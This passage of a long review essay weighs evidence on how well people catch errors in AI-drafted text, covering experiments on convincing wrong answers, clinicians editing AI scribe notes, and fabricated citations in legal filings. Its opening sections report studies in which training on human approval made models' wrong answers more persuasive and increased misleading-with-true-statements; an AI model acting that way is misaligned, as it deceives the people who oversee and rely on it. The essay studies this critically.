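Wen's group replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. That is true of many workplaces, but the original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how much that happens in normal training.

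The replication didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators, and it doesn't undermine their results. The evaluators saw two sets of wrong answers to the same questions and accepted far more of those from a model trained to please. This is still good evidence that wrong answers can become much more convincing without becoming any less wrong, but it's weak evidence that improving a model in the usual way has this effect. Wen's own results point to the same distinction, since when the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its remaining errors misled people far less often.

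The programming result is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun that experiment.

### Tests with more recent models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's explanation helps someone judge its answer. A checker judges the answer first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the checker judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the checker's average accuracy across the four groups after seeing the explanation, with each group weighted equally. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a checker who accepts every answer gets 0.5 however often the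 model is right.

Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because checkers were worse at recognising their wrong answers. The researchers also tested two smaller models at different stages of training. After one model had learned to imitate good examples, checkers recognised 71.7% of a group of especially deceptive wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. After it had also learned from people's preferences between responses, they recognised 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues think the extra training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removed useful clues.

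The checkers were AI models, which is a serious limitation. The researchers compared them with 19 students on 40 maths problems and found moderate agreement. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers without an explanation and 80.9% with one, so the explanations gave them no visible help. A second limitation, which Wen's group avoided, is that an accurate model's errors are on harder questions than a weak model's, and the scoring only partly allows for this.

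*Variation in Verification* (2025) handles that difficulty better, because it tests error detection on problems that every model got wrong at least once. It paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. The writer's capability strongly affected whether checkers noticed a wrong answer, and more capable writers made fewer surface-level errors. This is consistent with the idea that easy mistakes disappear first as models improve. But again, the checkers were all models rather than people.

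Zhu and colleagues ran the purest test of wording in these studies, and the results were less clear-cut. They had a model rewrite explanations in three styles (numbered steps, formal prose and simplified language) without changing the answers. For school arithmetic, every style made it harder for checkers to tell right answers from wrong ones, with scores falling by 0.015 to 0.080. Simplified language did the most harm, perhaps because it removed steps checkers could have used. For competition maths and factual questions, effects were small and went in both directions. If polish alone hid faults, scores should have fallen on every kind of question.

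What a model includes in its text may matter more. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied decisions people made after consulting an AI assistant in a marketplace. Training on human feedback nearly doubled the harm done by *paltering*, which is misleading someone with true statements. For example, a seller's assistant might praise a car's new tyres without mentioning the engine. The training made vague, evasive wording less misleading. A reviewer who checks whether each statement is true will approve the paltering version, just as she would approve the hospital letter that leaves out the warning about driving.

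### Editing better and worse drafts

Of the experiments so far, only the one on scientific abstracts asked people to edit a draft. Translators have edited machine drafts for longer than most people, and many now correct a machine's translation instead of starting from the original. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that better machine translations take less effort to correct, while bad ones can take more effort than translating from scratch. Translators also tend to make light changes to flawed wording when they should start the sentence again.

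Most of this research measures effort rather than the number of faults caught, and one can change without the other. A translator can replace a whole paragraph almost mechanically but may have to think hard about changing a single word. Fewer corrections to a newer system's work are therefore evidence of better drafts, but they don't show whether translators found a larger or smaller share of the errors.

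Do and colleagues examined particular errors in *audio description*, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Thirty people with no experience of writing it each worked on five two-minute videos, writing one description from scratch and editing AI drafts for the other four. The AI wrote two of the drafts with only a simple instruction to describe the scene, and the other two after also receiving professional guidelines and information about the video.

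People took about 14 minutes when they started from the better drafts, compared with 31 minutes from the worse drafts and 38 minutes from scratch. They deleted an average of 1.1 passages from the better drafts and 11.3 from the worse ones. By the researchers' measure, 93% of a better draft remained after editing, compared with 67% of a worse one.

Some errors also survived. For an origami video, a better draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. For a neuroscience video, the draft described a circle as being around the centre of the neuron, when it was around the centre of one part. Two of 15 editors changed that sentence. A professional describer spotted the mistake.

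The video gave every editor an independent source, and the participants used it to correct another error in the origami draft, which said the paper was folded diagonally instead of horizontally. A wrong fold is obvious to anyone watching. To catch the wrong angle, an editor has to check how far the paper turned, and has no reason to do that when the sentence reads well.

The study can't show that the better draft hid these errors, because the researchers didn't put the same mistakes into the worse drafts. People might have missed them there too.

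The one comparable omission points the other way. Both drafts of a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Five of the eight people who reviewed the better draft restored it, but only one of the six who reviewed the worse draft did. Those six had much more to fix, and may have had no attention left for what was missing. Chance could easily produce such a gap in groups this small, but clumsy drafts can also lead reviewers to miss faults by keeping them busy with problems such as repetition.

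Of the 16 people who described that video from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, compared with six of the 14 who had one of the two drafts. A difference this large would seldom arise by chance, but the researchers picked out this example afterwards. Without a draft, people had to decide for themselves what mattered in the video. One participant preferred this, to avoid "bias for observation".

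The editors also added faults. One changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although nothing in the video identified the red sauce. A count of edits would record this change as a human improvement.

### Fewer faults or fewer found

The number of mistakes that reviewers miss is what matters for patients, and it depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and what share of them reviewers find. Better models make fewer mistakes, but it still matters if reviewers find a smaller share of them.

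Wen's experiment measured something close to a catch rate. Because the answers' accuracy hardly changed, the lower rate would also have meant that more faults escaped. Zhu's scores measure how well checkers recognise right and wrong answers, but not how many answers are wrong. Do and colleagues report how many editors caught particular errors, but didn't count every error left in the finished descriptions. Zhou's study measures both how often answers are wrong and how often people catch the wrong ones, but doesn't combine the two for successive models. So none of these studies shows whether more or fewer faults escape human review as models improve.

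A rough calculation suggests that a more accurate model can leave slightly fewer errors undetected even if reviewers catch a much smaller share of them. In the failed replication, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the number of wrong answers per 100 fell from 51 to 28. If, pessimistically, people's catch rate fell as far as it did in Wen's original comparison, from 53.3% to 29.8%, they would have missed about 24 wrong answers before and about 20 afterwards. Without the improvement in accuracy, as in Wen's own experiment, the same drop in catch rate would mean missing about 36.

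The more faults a reviewer already misses, the less is lost if she stops checking. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Even if they stopped checking altogether, fewer faulty drafts would get through than before, as long as the software cut the number of faulty drafts by more than a third. If fluent drafts and rarer faults led a reviewer who misses only one fault in ten to stop checking, the software would have to remove over 90% of the faults to make up for it. Both figures assume that the number of drafts stays the same.

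Counting faults treats them all as equally harmful, and the faults that remain may differ from the usual ones. If models stop making obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be like the 45-degree turn in the origami video, which looks right to a reviewer and may look right to everyone after her. Blind people following the video can't see how far the paper turned, so they can only discover the error by folding the fish and finding that it doesn't work.

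## Field trials and records of what reviewers change

Hospitals that use AI to draft notes and letters can keep both the draft and the version that a clinician signed. Comparing the two takes little effort, and it covers far more documents than any experiment with planted errors, all written for real patients and under deadline.

Comparing a draft with the signed version shows what the reviewer changed, but not whether either version was correct. Suppose a draft says 50 mg and the signed letter says 5 mg. The doctor may have corrected a tenfold overdose or created a tenfold underdose, and only the prescription would show which. If both versions say 50 mg, the comparison shows no change, even if the dose is dangerous. To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to check both versions against an independent source, such as the chart or a recording. This is slow, and few have done it.

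### What clinicians change

Many clinics now use *AI scribes*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 sections of such notes before and after clinicians finalised them. The clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542. They seem to cut and add more than they reword, although a completely rewritten sentence may count as one deletion and one insertion.

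Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, read 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted 713 edits by subject, some under more than one heading. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Another 7% swapped everyday words for technical ones or the reverse, and 4% changed how certain a statement sounded.

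Many of these edits look like factual corrections. One clinician changed a dose of "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". But Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations and didn't check whether the draft or the final note was right. Some edits also added details that a general-purpose draft could hardly be expected to include, such as a hand surgeon's measurements of sensation in particular fingers. And because the researchers sampled notes that clinicians had edited, they left out unedited drafts, in which any errors would have gone uncorrected.

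Edits can also make a draft worse. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) used a language model to sort clinicians' edits to AI-drafted hospital summaries. The researchers told the model that an edit might introduce a new error, add something the patient's notes don't support, or only change the style. The model could compare both versions with the patient's notes, which is much better than comparing the versions only with each other. Even so, a statement that the notes don't support could be correct, because the doctor may have just learned it at the bedside.

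Some people edit AI drafts much more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) groups 207 clinicians by how much they changed the everyday and medical vocabulary in their drafts. Of these, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily, and four accepted their drafts almost unchanged. A hospital would have good reason to check those four clinicians' notes, but not to assume that the clinicians hadn't read their drafts.

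### A trial in a children's emergency department

In a trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, researchers looked for faults that reviewers had left in discharge paperwork. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of paperwork. Staff either assembled the documents from a standard template or started from a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

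Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had made 22 additions that the record didn't support, and the clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and they corrected only six (27%). With so few faults, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for the additions and 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though a few careful or careless clinicians could each have reviewed several of the faults.

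Doctors write in shorthand, and a model that turns their notes into full sentences has to work out what each abbreviation stands for. "PE", for example, can mean a physical examination or a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung. If the model picks the wrong meaning, the sentence still reads well and appears where the doctor expects to find her own words, so she may read what she meant instead of what is there. An unsupported addition is more likely to surprise her, because she never made that claim. This explanation is a guess, since the trial didn't measure what the doctors were thinking.

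A less worrying explanation is that the doctors saw some of the wrong expansions and left them because they were unimportant. Nobody rated any discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. If the surviving errors were trivial, the 27% partly reflects what doctors think is worth fixing. But finding no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 20, which would affect many children in a busy department.

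The hospital's edit log would have shown that clinicians changed 83% of the drafts, which would have made their review look more thorough than it was. They left in 20 of the 44 known faults of these two kinds. Yesil also concludes that the number of edits does not prove safety.

The trial mainly tested whether families understood the child's care better, and the two groups scored almost identically. The researchers measured whether the family's understanding agreed with the record, so a family that believed a mistake in the record would presumably have scored well.

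### When editing makes a draft worse

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a Korean study, five of six doctors deleted a mention of a splint that the AI draft had made up. The doctors' own handwritten notes often left out the same information as the drafts. The study also measured how editing changed text that was mostly sound, which few studies have done.

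The six doctors first wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other emergency physicians then rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| Quality | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
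| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones on every measure, but they were less complete and less correct than the drafts the doctors had started from. Losing some completeness is reasonable if it makes the note shorter. The loss of correctness is harder to justify, and it suggests that the doctors rejected some draft text that was correct.

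The loss was small, however, at 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the raters agreed rather poorly about correctness. They also saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each doctor's versions, and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the drafts no longer had a significant advantage on any measure. The safer reading is that editing didn't make these notes more correct on average, even though the doctors removed the one invention nearly every time.

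The doctors had also worked through every case themselves earlier the same day, so they had already decided what each note should contain, an advantage that reviewers seldom have. This makes it less surprising that they succeeded with the splint, and more surprising that their edited notes resembled the AI drafts more closely than their own handwritten ones. They spent a median of 32 seconds on an edited note and 69.5 seconds on a handwritten one.

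In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, AI drafts that clinicians had edited generally scored higher than documents they had written manually. The trial compared only those two kinds of document, so the higher scores could be due to the draft, the editing or both.

### Where "63.6% to 7.8%" comes from

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper cites this figure in a passage about clinicians checking AI-generated notes.

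The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds and consulting the patient's record when necessary. They compared all three versions with this transcript so they could count the errors that nobody had noticed.

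| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the improvement happened before any doctor saw the text. The transcriptionists, who had the recording and whose only job was to correct the note, removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the rest, working mainly from memory. Half of them signed the note more than 23 hours after it came back, and one took 146 days. The famous figure is therefore good evidence for review by a trained person with a recording, but much weaker evidence for review by a busy doctor with a draft.

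That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the transcriptionists had already dealt with the easy errors. But the doctors also missed some of the easiest ones. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they type a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues saw this as a sign that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

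The doctors' review reduced some kinds of error more than others. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, errors about medicines fell from 15 to six, but errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and errors about physical examinations stayed at 15. These numbers are small and net, since a doctor can add an error as well as remove one.

One dictated prescription called for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped the words for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put them back. The signed note therefore described a dose every four hours, whether or not the patient needed it.

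Some of the software's other mistakes were much easier to see, even without the recording, such as "layman will try therapy" where the doctor had said "lamotrigine therapy". A language model would seldom make such an obvious mistake, so even a transcriptionist might catch a smaller share of the errors in a modern AI draft.

### How often AI notes contain serious faults

At University of California, Davis Health, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the assessed drafts left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% misused something people had actually said, as in one draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

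Doctors rated most of these errors as mild or moderate. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that wasn't the plan. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error this serious. Nobody checked how many of these errors remained in the signed notes.

The software's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those 143 notes as in the assessed drafts, seven or eight notes with serious errors went into patients' records unedited. The real number may well be lower, because doctors had more reason to leave a good draft unchanged.

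Doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, yet they edited 85% of the notes for which there are figures. Unless the two samples were very different, much of the editing was unrelated to the kinds of error the assessment covered. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

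The doctors were assessing drafts of their own consultations, so an omission counted only if the doctor remembered what was missing. Auditors who compare the note with a recording or transcript don't rely on the doctor's memory, but they have to decide what counts as an error. *One note in three*, which used AI models to verify suspected errors in notes from three commercial scribes, found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. But when the researchers changed only the instructions to the verifying model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital's estimate of how often its AI notes are wrong can therefore depend heavily on the instructions given to the verifier.

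A Stanford pilot that gave 11 doctors AI-drafted summaries of their patients' hospital stays had a similar weakness. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system drafted a summary every night, checked it against the patient's notes and added citations. Over ten weeks, doctors used its text for 57% of discharges. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented information in 2%. They rated about 88% as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that this one posed no risk.

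The Stanford researchers counted only omissions that a physician had identified, so their statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" was bound to be true. Someone would have had to go through the charts to find out how many omissions physicians had missed.

More than 65% of the doctors thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third thought it saved over 15 minutes a summary, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and wasn't statistically significant. The tool may still be worth having, since average scores for work exhaustion fell. But people who can misjudge their own time by that much could also misjudge how many faults they have caught, which is harder to measure.

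### Drafts that clinicians decline to use

Clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine clinics in Colorado used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists similar rates from other live pilots. The rate was 20% in one. In another, it rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses, but clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

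This looks very different from Biro's experiment, in which many doctors sent faulty drafts unchanged. Doctors may be more careful with real patients. But a clinician can also ignore a draft for reasons unrelated to its faults, perhaps because she has already started typing. One of the Colorado drafts, replying to a patient with unusual nasal discharge, raised the possibility of a spinal fluid leak. The researchers said this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant to the clinic that received the message, and the software had no way to identify which clinic the draft was for.

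In Colorado, eight of the 12 nurses thought there was minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that the physicians' messages may have been more complex and harder for the model to answer. The physicians may also have noticed errors that the nurses didn't. Patients received the drafts with a note that a named person had edited the automatic text, presumably even if that person had changed nothing.

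Reviewers remove some errors by choosing which drafts to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts. An automated checker found 36 errors in the drafts they used and 989 in the ones they discarded. The clinicians therefore removed 96% of the errors, but largely because they discarded 92% of the drafts. If they had picked 132 drafts at random, those drafts would have contained about 86 errors, so their choices more than halved the number of errors before they edited anything.

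A physician who discards a draft has spent time reading it and still has to write a reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-written replies with the ones physicians had written. The AI replies were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said that editing 75% of a message may take a physician more effort than writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would have to need less than 30% editing to help substantially.

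The researchers then trained models to write more like the physicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes how they used a second model to add a particular kind of content to a drafted reply or remove it. They then trained the drafting model to prefer one version over another, such as the fuller reply over the original. Dartmouth reports that adapting the AI to individual physicians can cut editing by 26%. The team calculated that figure by comparing texts and hasn't yet measured how long physicians spend editing. A reply that matches what a physician would have written also repeats the physician's mistakes, so less editing doesn't guarantee fewer faults.

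### Which faults review removes in practice

In both emergency department studies, doctors removed most of the events and claims that the AI had made up. They usually knew, or could see from the record, that an invented event, such as applying a splint, had not happened. They did much worse at catching a few wrong words in a statement they expected to see, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The dictated notes fit this pattern, since most of the diagnosis errors that reached the doctors were still there after they signed the notes.

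The transcriptionists did best. They had a complete independent source to check against, time to use it and no other task. Because they had all these advantages at once, their success can't be attributed to any one of them. The doctors who signed the same notes knew more medicine and had met the patients, yet they left half of the remaining serious errors in place. Expertise helps a reviewer recognise a fault only if she reads the sentence and has some reason to doubt it.

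There is less evidence on omissions. Zhou and colleagues counted the places where dictated words were missing and found 2,829 in the software's text, 174 after transcriptionists had corrected it, and 133 in the notes doctors signed. The doctors' review therefore reduced the number of omissions by only about a quarter. The Davis and Korean studies counted omissions in AI drafts, but not how many of them doctors repaired.

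In the patient-message study, drafts that failed to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common among those that clinicians chose to use than among those they discarded. That difference amounts to one or two of the 132 drafts, so it could easily be chance, but it is also what we would expect if people choose drafts based on what they say and overlook what they leave out.

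Clinicians sometimes notice what a draft lacks. In the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant. Even a careful check of the diet advice wouldn't have led to that question.

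## Reported failures after a person had signed off

Hospital software can keep both the draft and the signed note, but lawyers, newspapers and consultants seldom publish their drafts, so their failures mostly become known when an outsider notices an error. A handful of such cases can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. But when a judge or reporter asks questions, the people involved have to explain who looked at the text and what they did with it, which hospital edit logs seldom show.

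### Several reviewers and a false brief

On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs in a Delaware lawsuit about legal fees filed a brief. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The judge, Lori Will, describes what followed in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

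The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. The day after the complaint, he filed a corrected brief that kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them. One statement cited a real 2002 decision for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have a personal financial stake in its success. The decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

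*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the court's final ruling that November. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without looking at the cited cases or rechecking the citations himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but excused the firm because of these precautions. She didn't order him to take another course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

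The junior staff's review failed, and the signer never did one. The junior staff may have caught some faults without anyone entering their corrections, a possibility Will's order asked about. The correction is more worrying than the original brief because by then the lawyer knew the text was faulty and his opponents had told him where. He treated the quotation marks as the problem. Many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* made a similar mistake by running extra checks unrelated to the actual defect.

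A much larger firm had a similar failure three months later. Sullivan & Cromwell, which has more than 900 lawyers, had to apologise for an emergency motion containing invented citations that it had filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a second review missed the citations. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented other parties in the case, found them.

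Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and the documents filed with it, including wrong page numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. The firm had told its lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It wrote in its letter to the court that some of the errors seemed to be at least partly human error. The second review missed those too, so the firm's checking was probably weak before anyone there used AI.

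Extra reviewers help only if they do some checking of their own. The Delaware lawyer relied on his junior staff, who could naturally assume that the partner who signs a brief will read it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes another Delaware case, in which three lawyers were responsible for a brief with AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer who represents an out-of-town team before the local court. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors.

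### Drafts that nobody checked

In some well-known failures of human review, nobody had reviewed the text. In August 2026 a federal judge declined to punish a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments "without proper review", but warned that she might do so next time (Choe-Groves, 2026).

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out serious errors. An opinion by Julien Neals in New Jersey misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed quotations to them that they didn't contain. An order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi named people who weren't parties to the lawsuit and quoted words that weren't in the state law at issue. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to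 help with drafting. Both wrote that staff had published a draft before it went through the usual checks.

If that is right, these cases show how easily staff can mistake a draft for a finished decision, and the fluency of AI text may have made that mistake easier here. The cases don't show how well judges catch faults in AI drafts.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too. Ten of the 15 recommended books did not exist, although most of them were credited to well-known living novelists. The writer told the news site 404 Media that he normally checked what AI gave him but had not done so this time. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement containing the list, but readers would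 have had no reason to suspect this because it came with their Sunday paper.

It's less clear what happened at Deloitte. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on its system for penalising jobseekers. It had paid the firm about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. The book didn't exist. Rudge told the Associated Press that he had found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the corrected version, published in October, disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model.

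The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, which is reassuring only if they had never depended on the missing sources. It is not public whether anyone at Deloitte checked the references before delivery, so a reviewer may have missed the problem, or there may have been no review. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes similar trouble later at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors.

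The table compares these cases. The times are rough estimates, assuming it takes two minutes to check whether a book, article or case exists and 15 minutes to check whether a case supports a particular statement.

| Text | What a reviewer could have checked it against | Time needed | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware fees brief | The cited cases | 15 minutes per case | Opposing lawyers |
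| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | The cited cases | 15 minutes per case | Another party's lawyers |
| New Jersey opinion | The cited cases | 15 minutes per case | Lawyers for the company being sued |
| Mississippi order | The list of parties and the state law | A few minutes for the names | Lawyers for the state |
| Newspaper reading list | A library catalogue | Half an hour for 15 books | Readers |
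| Deloitte report | Library catalogues and the court judgment | About five hours for 141 references | A university researcher |

Finding these errors did not require rare expertise or secret documents. Five hours of checking is not much on a contract worth A$440,000, but a legal brief that cites 40 cases would take ten hours to check properly, and an emergency motion may not allow that. Whether someone catches such errors also depends on who happens to read the text. The opposing lawyers had the same sources and a much stronger reason to use them, since a false citation discredits the other side, and Rudge recognised a colleague's name.

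Failed reviews and missing reviews need different remedies. Suppose an office reviews 80% of its drafts and its reviewers catch 70% of the faults in them, so that it removes 56% of all faults. Training reviewers to catch 80% would raise this to 64%, while reviewing every draft would raise it to 70%. Better training would not have helped with the reading list, because what it needed was someone to check it against a library catalogue.

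### What the case counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court cases involving material that AI made up. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases on the list, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the total as 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

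The numbers now seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin will probably find more cases from recent months, so some of this fall may disappear. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the list had only 712 when that year began, so he must have found over 200 older cases since then.

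Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, fewer invented citations are reaching courts because AI drafts contain fewer of them, and reviewers may be no more careful than before. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", which is a fair reaction to a couple of thousand cases from courts worldwide. But a count of failures can't show how well review works without a *denominator*, the total number of faulty drafts that reviewers saw.

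The 2,334 known cases are not enough to calculate how often review catches invented citations, because lawyers don't report the ones they delete before filing. If 100,000 drafts of court documents had contained an invented citation and only the known cases had got through, review would have caught nearly 98% of them. If only 5,000 drafts had contained one, review would have caught 53%. The true catch rate would be lower in both examples, because some invented citations reach the court unnoticed.

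Some researchers have tried to estimate how many court documents involve AI. One paper found that the share of AI-generated text in federal filings by people without lawyers rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law published a critique objecting that the paper relied on AI-detection software and overlooked other reasons why people without lawyers go to court. Such software can be sensitive to its settings. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints in which changing one setting moved the share of a sample flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. The Stanford researchers calibrated their estimates against known cases and concluded that by 2026 about a third of the complaints that lawyers filed in one California county showed signs of AI assistance. Even if accurate, such estimates don't measure how many of the AI-assisted drafts were faulty.

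The lists also mix very different reviewers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), a British barrister, classifies 64% of the entries in a similar collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, as involving such people and 18% as involving lawyers and their staff. Lawyers may well be better reviewers, but Lee warns that his figures don't establish how error rates compare, and nobody knows how many AI drafts each group has filed. People without a lawyer may also not know where to look up a case, so the independent source exists but is hard for them to use.

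Lee's collection includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, because it is often hard to prove where an error came from. People can also make wild mistakes without AI. Law360's *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors* reports that three lawyers persuaded a judge that sloppy editing, not AI, had caused the startling errors in their brief.

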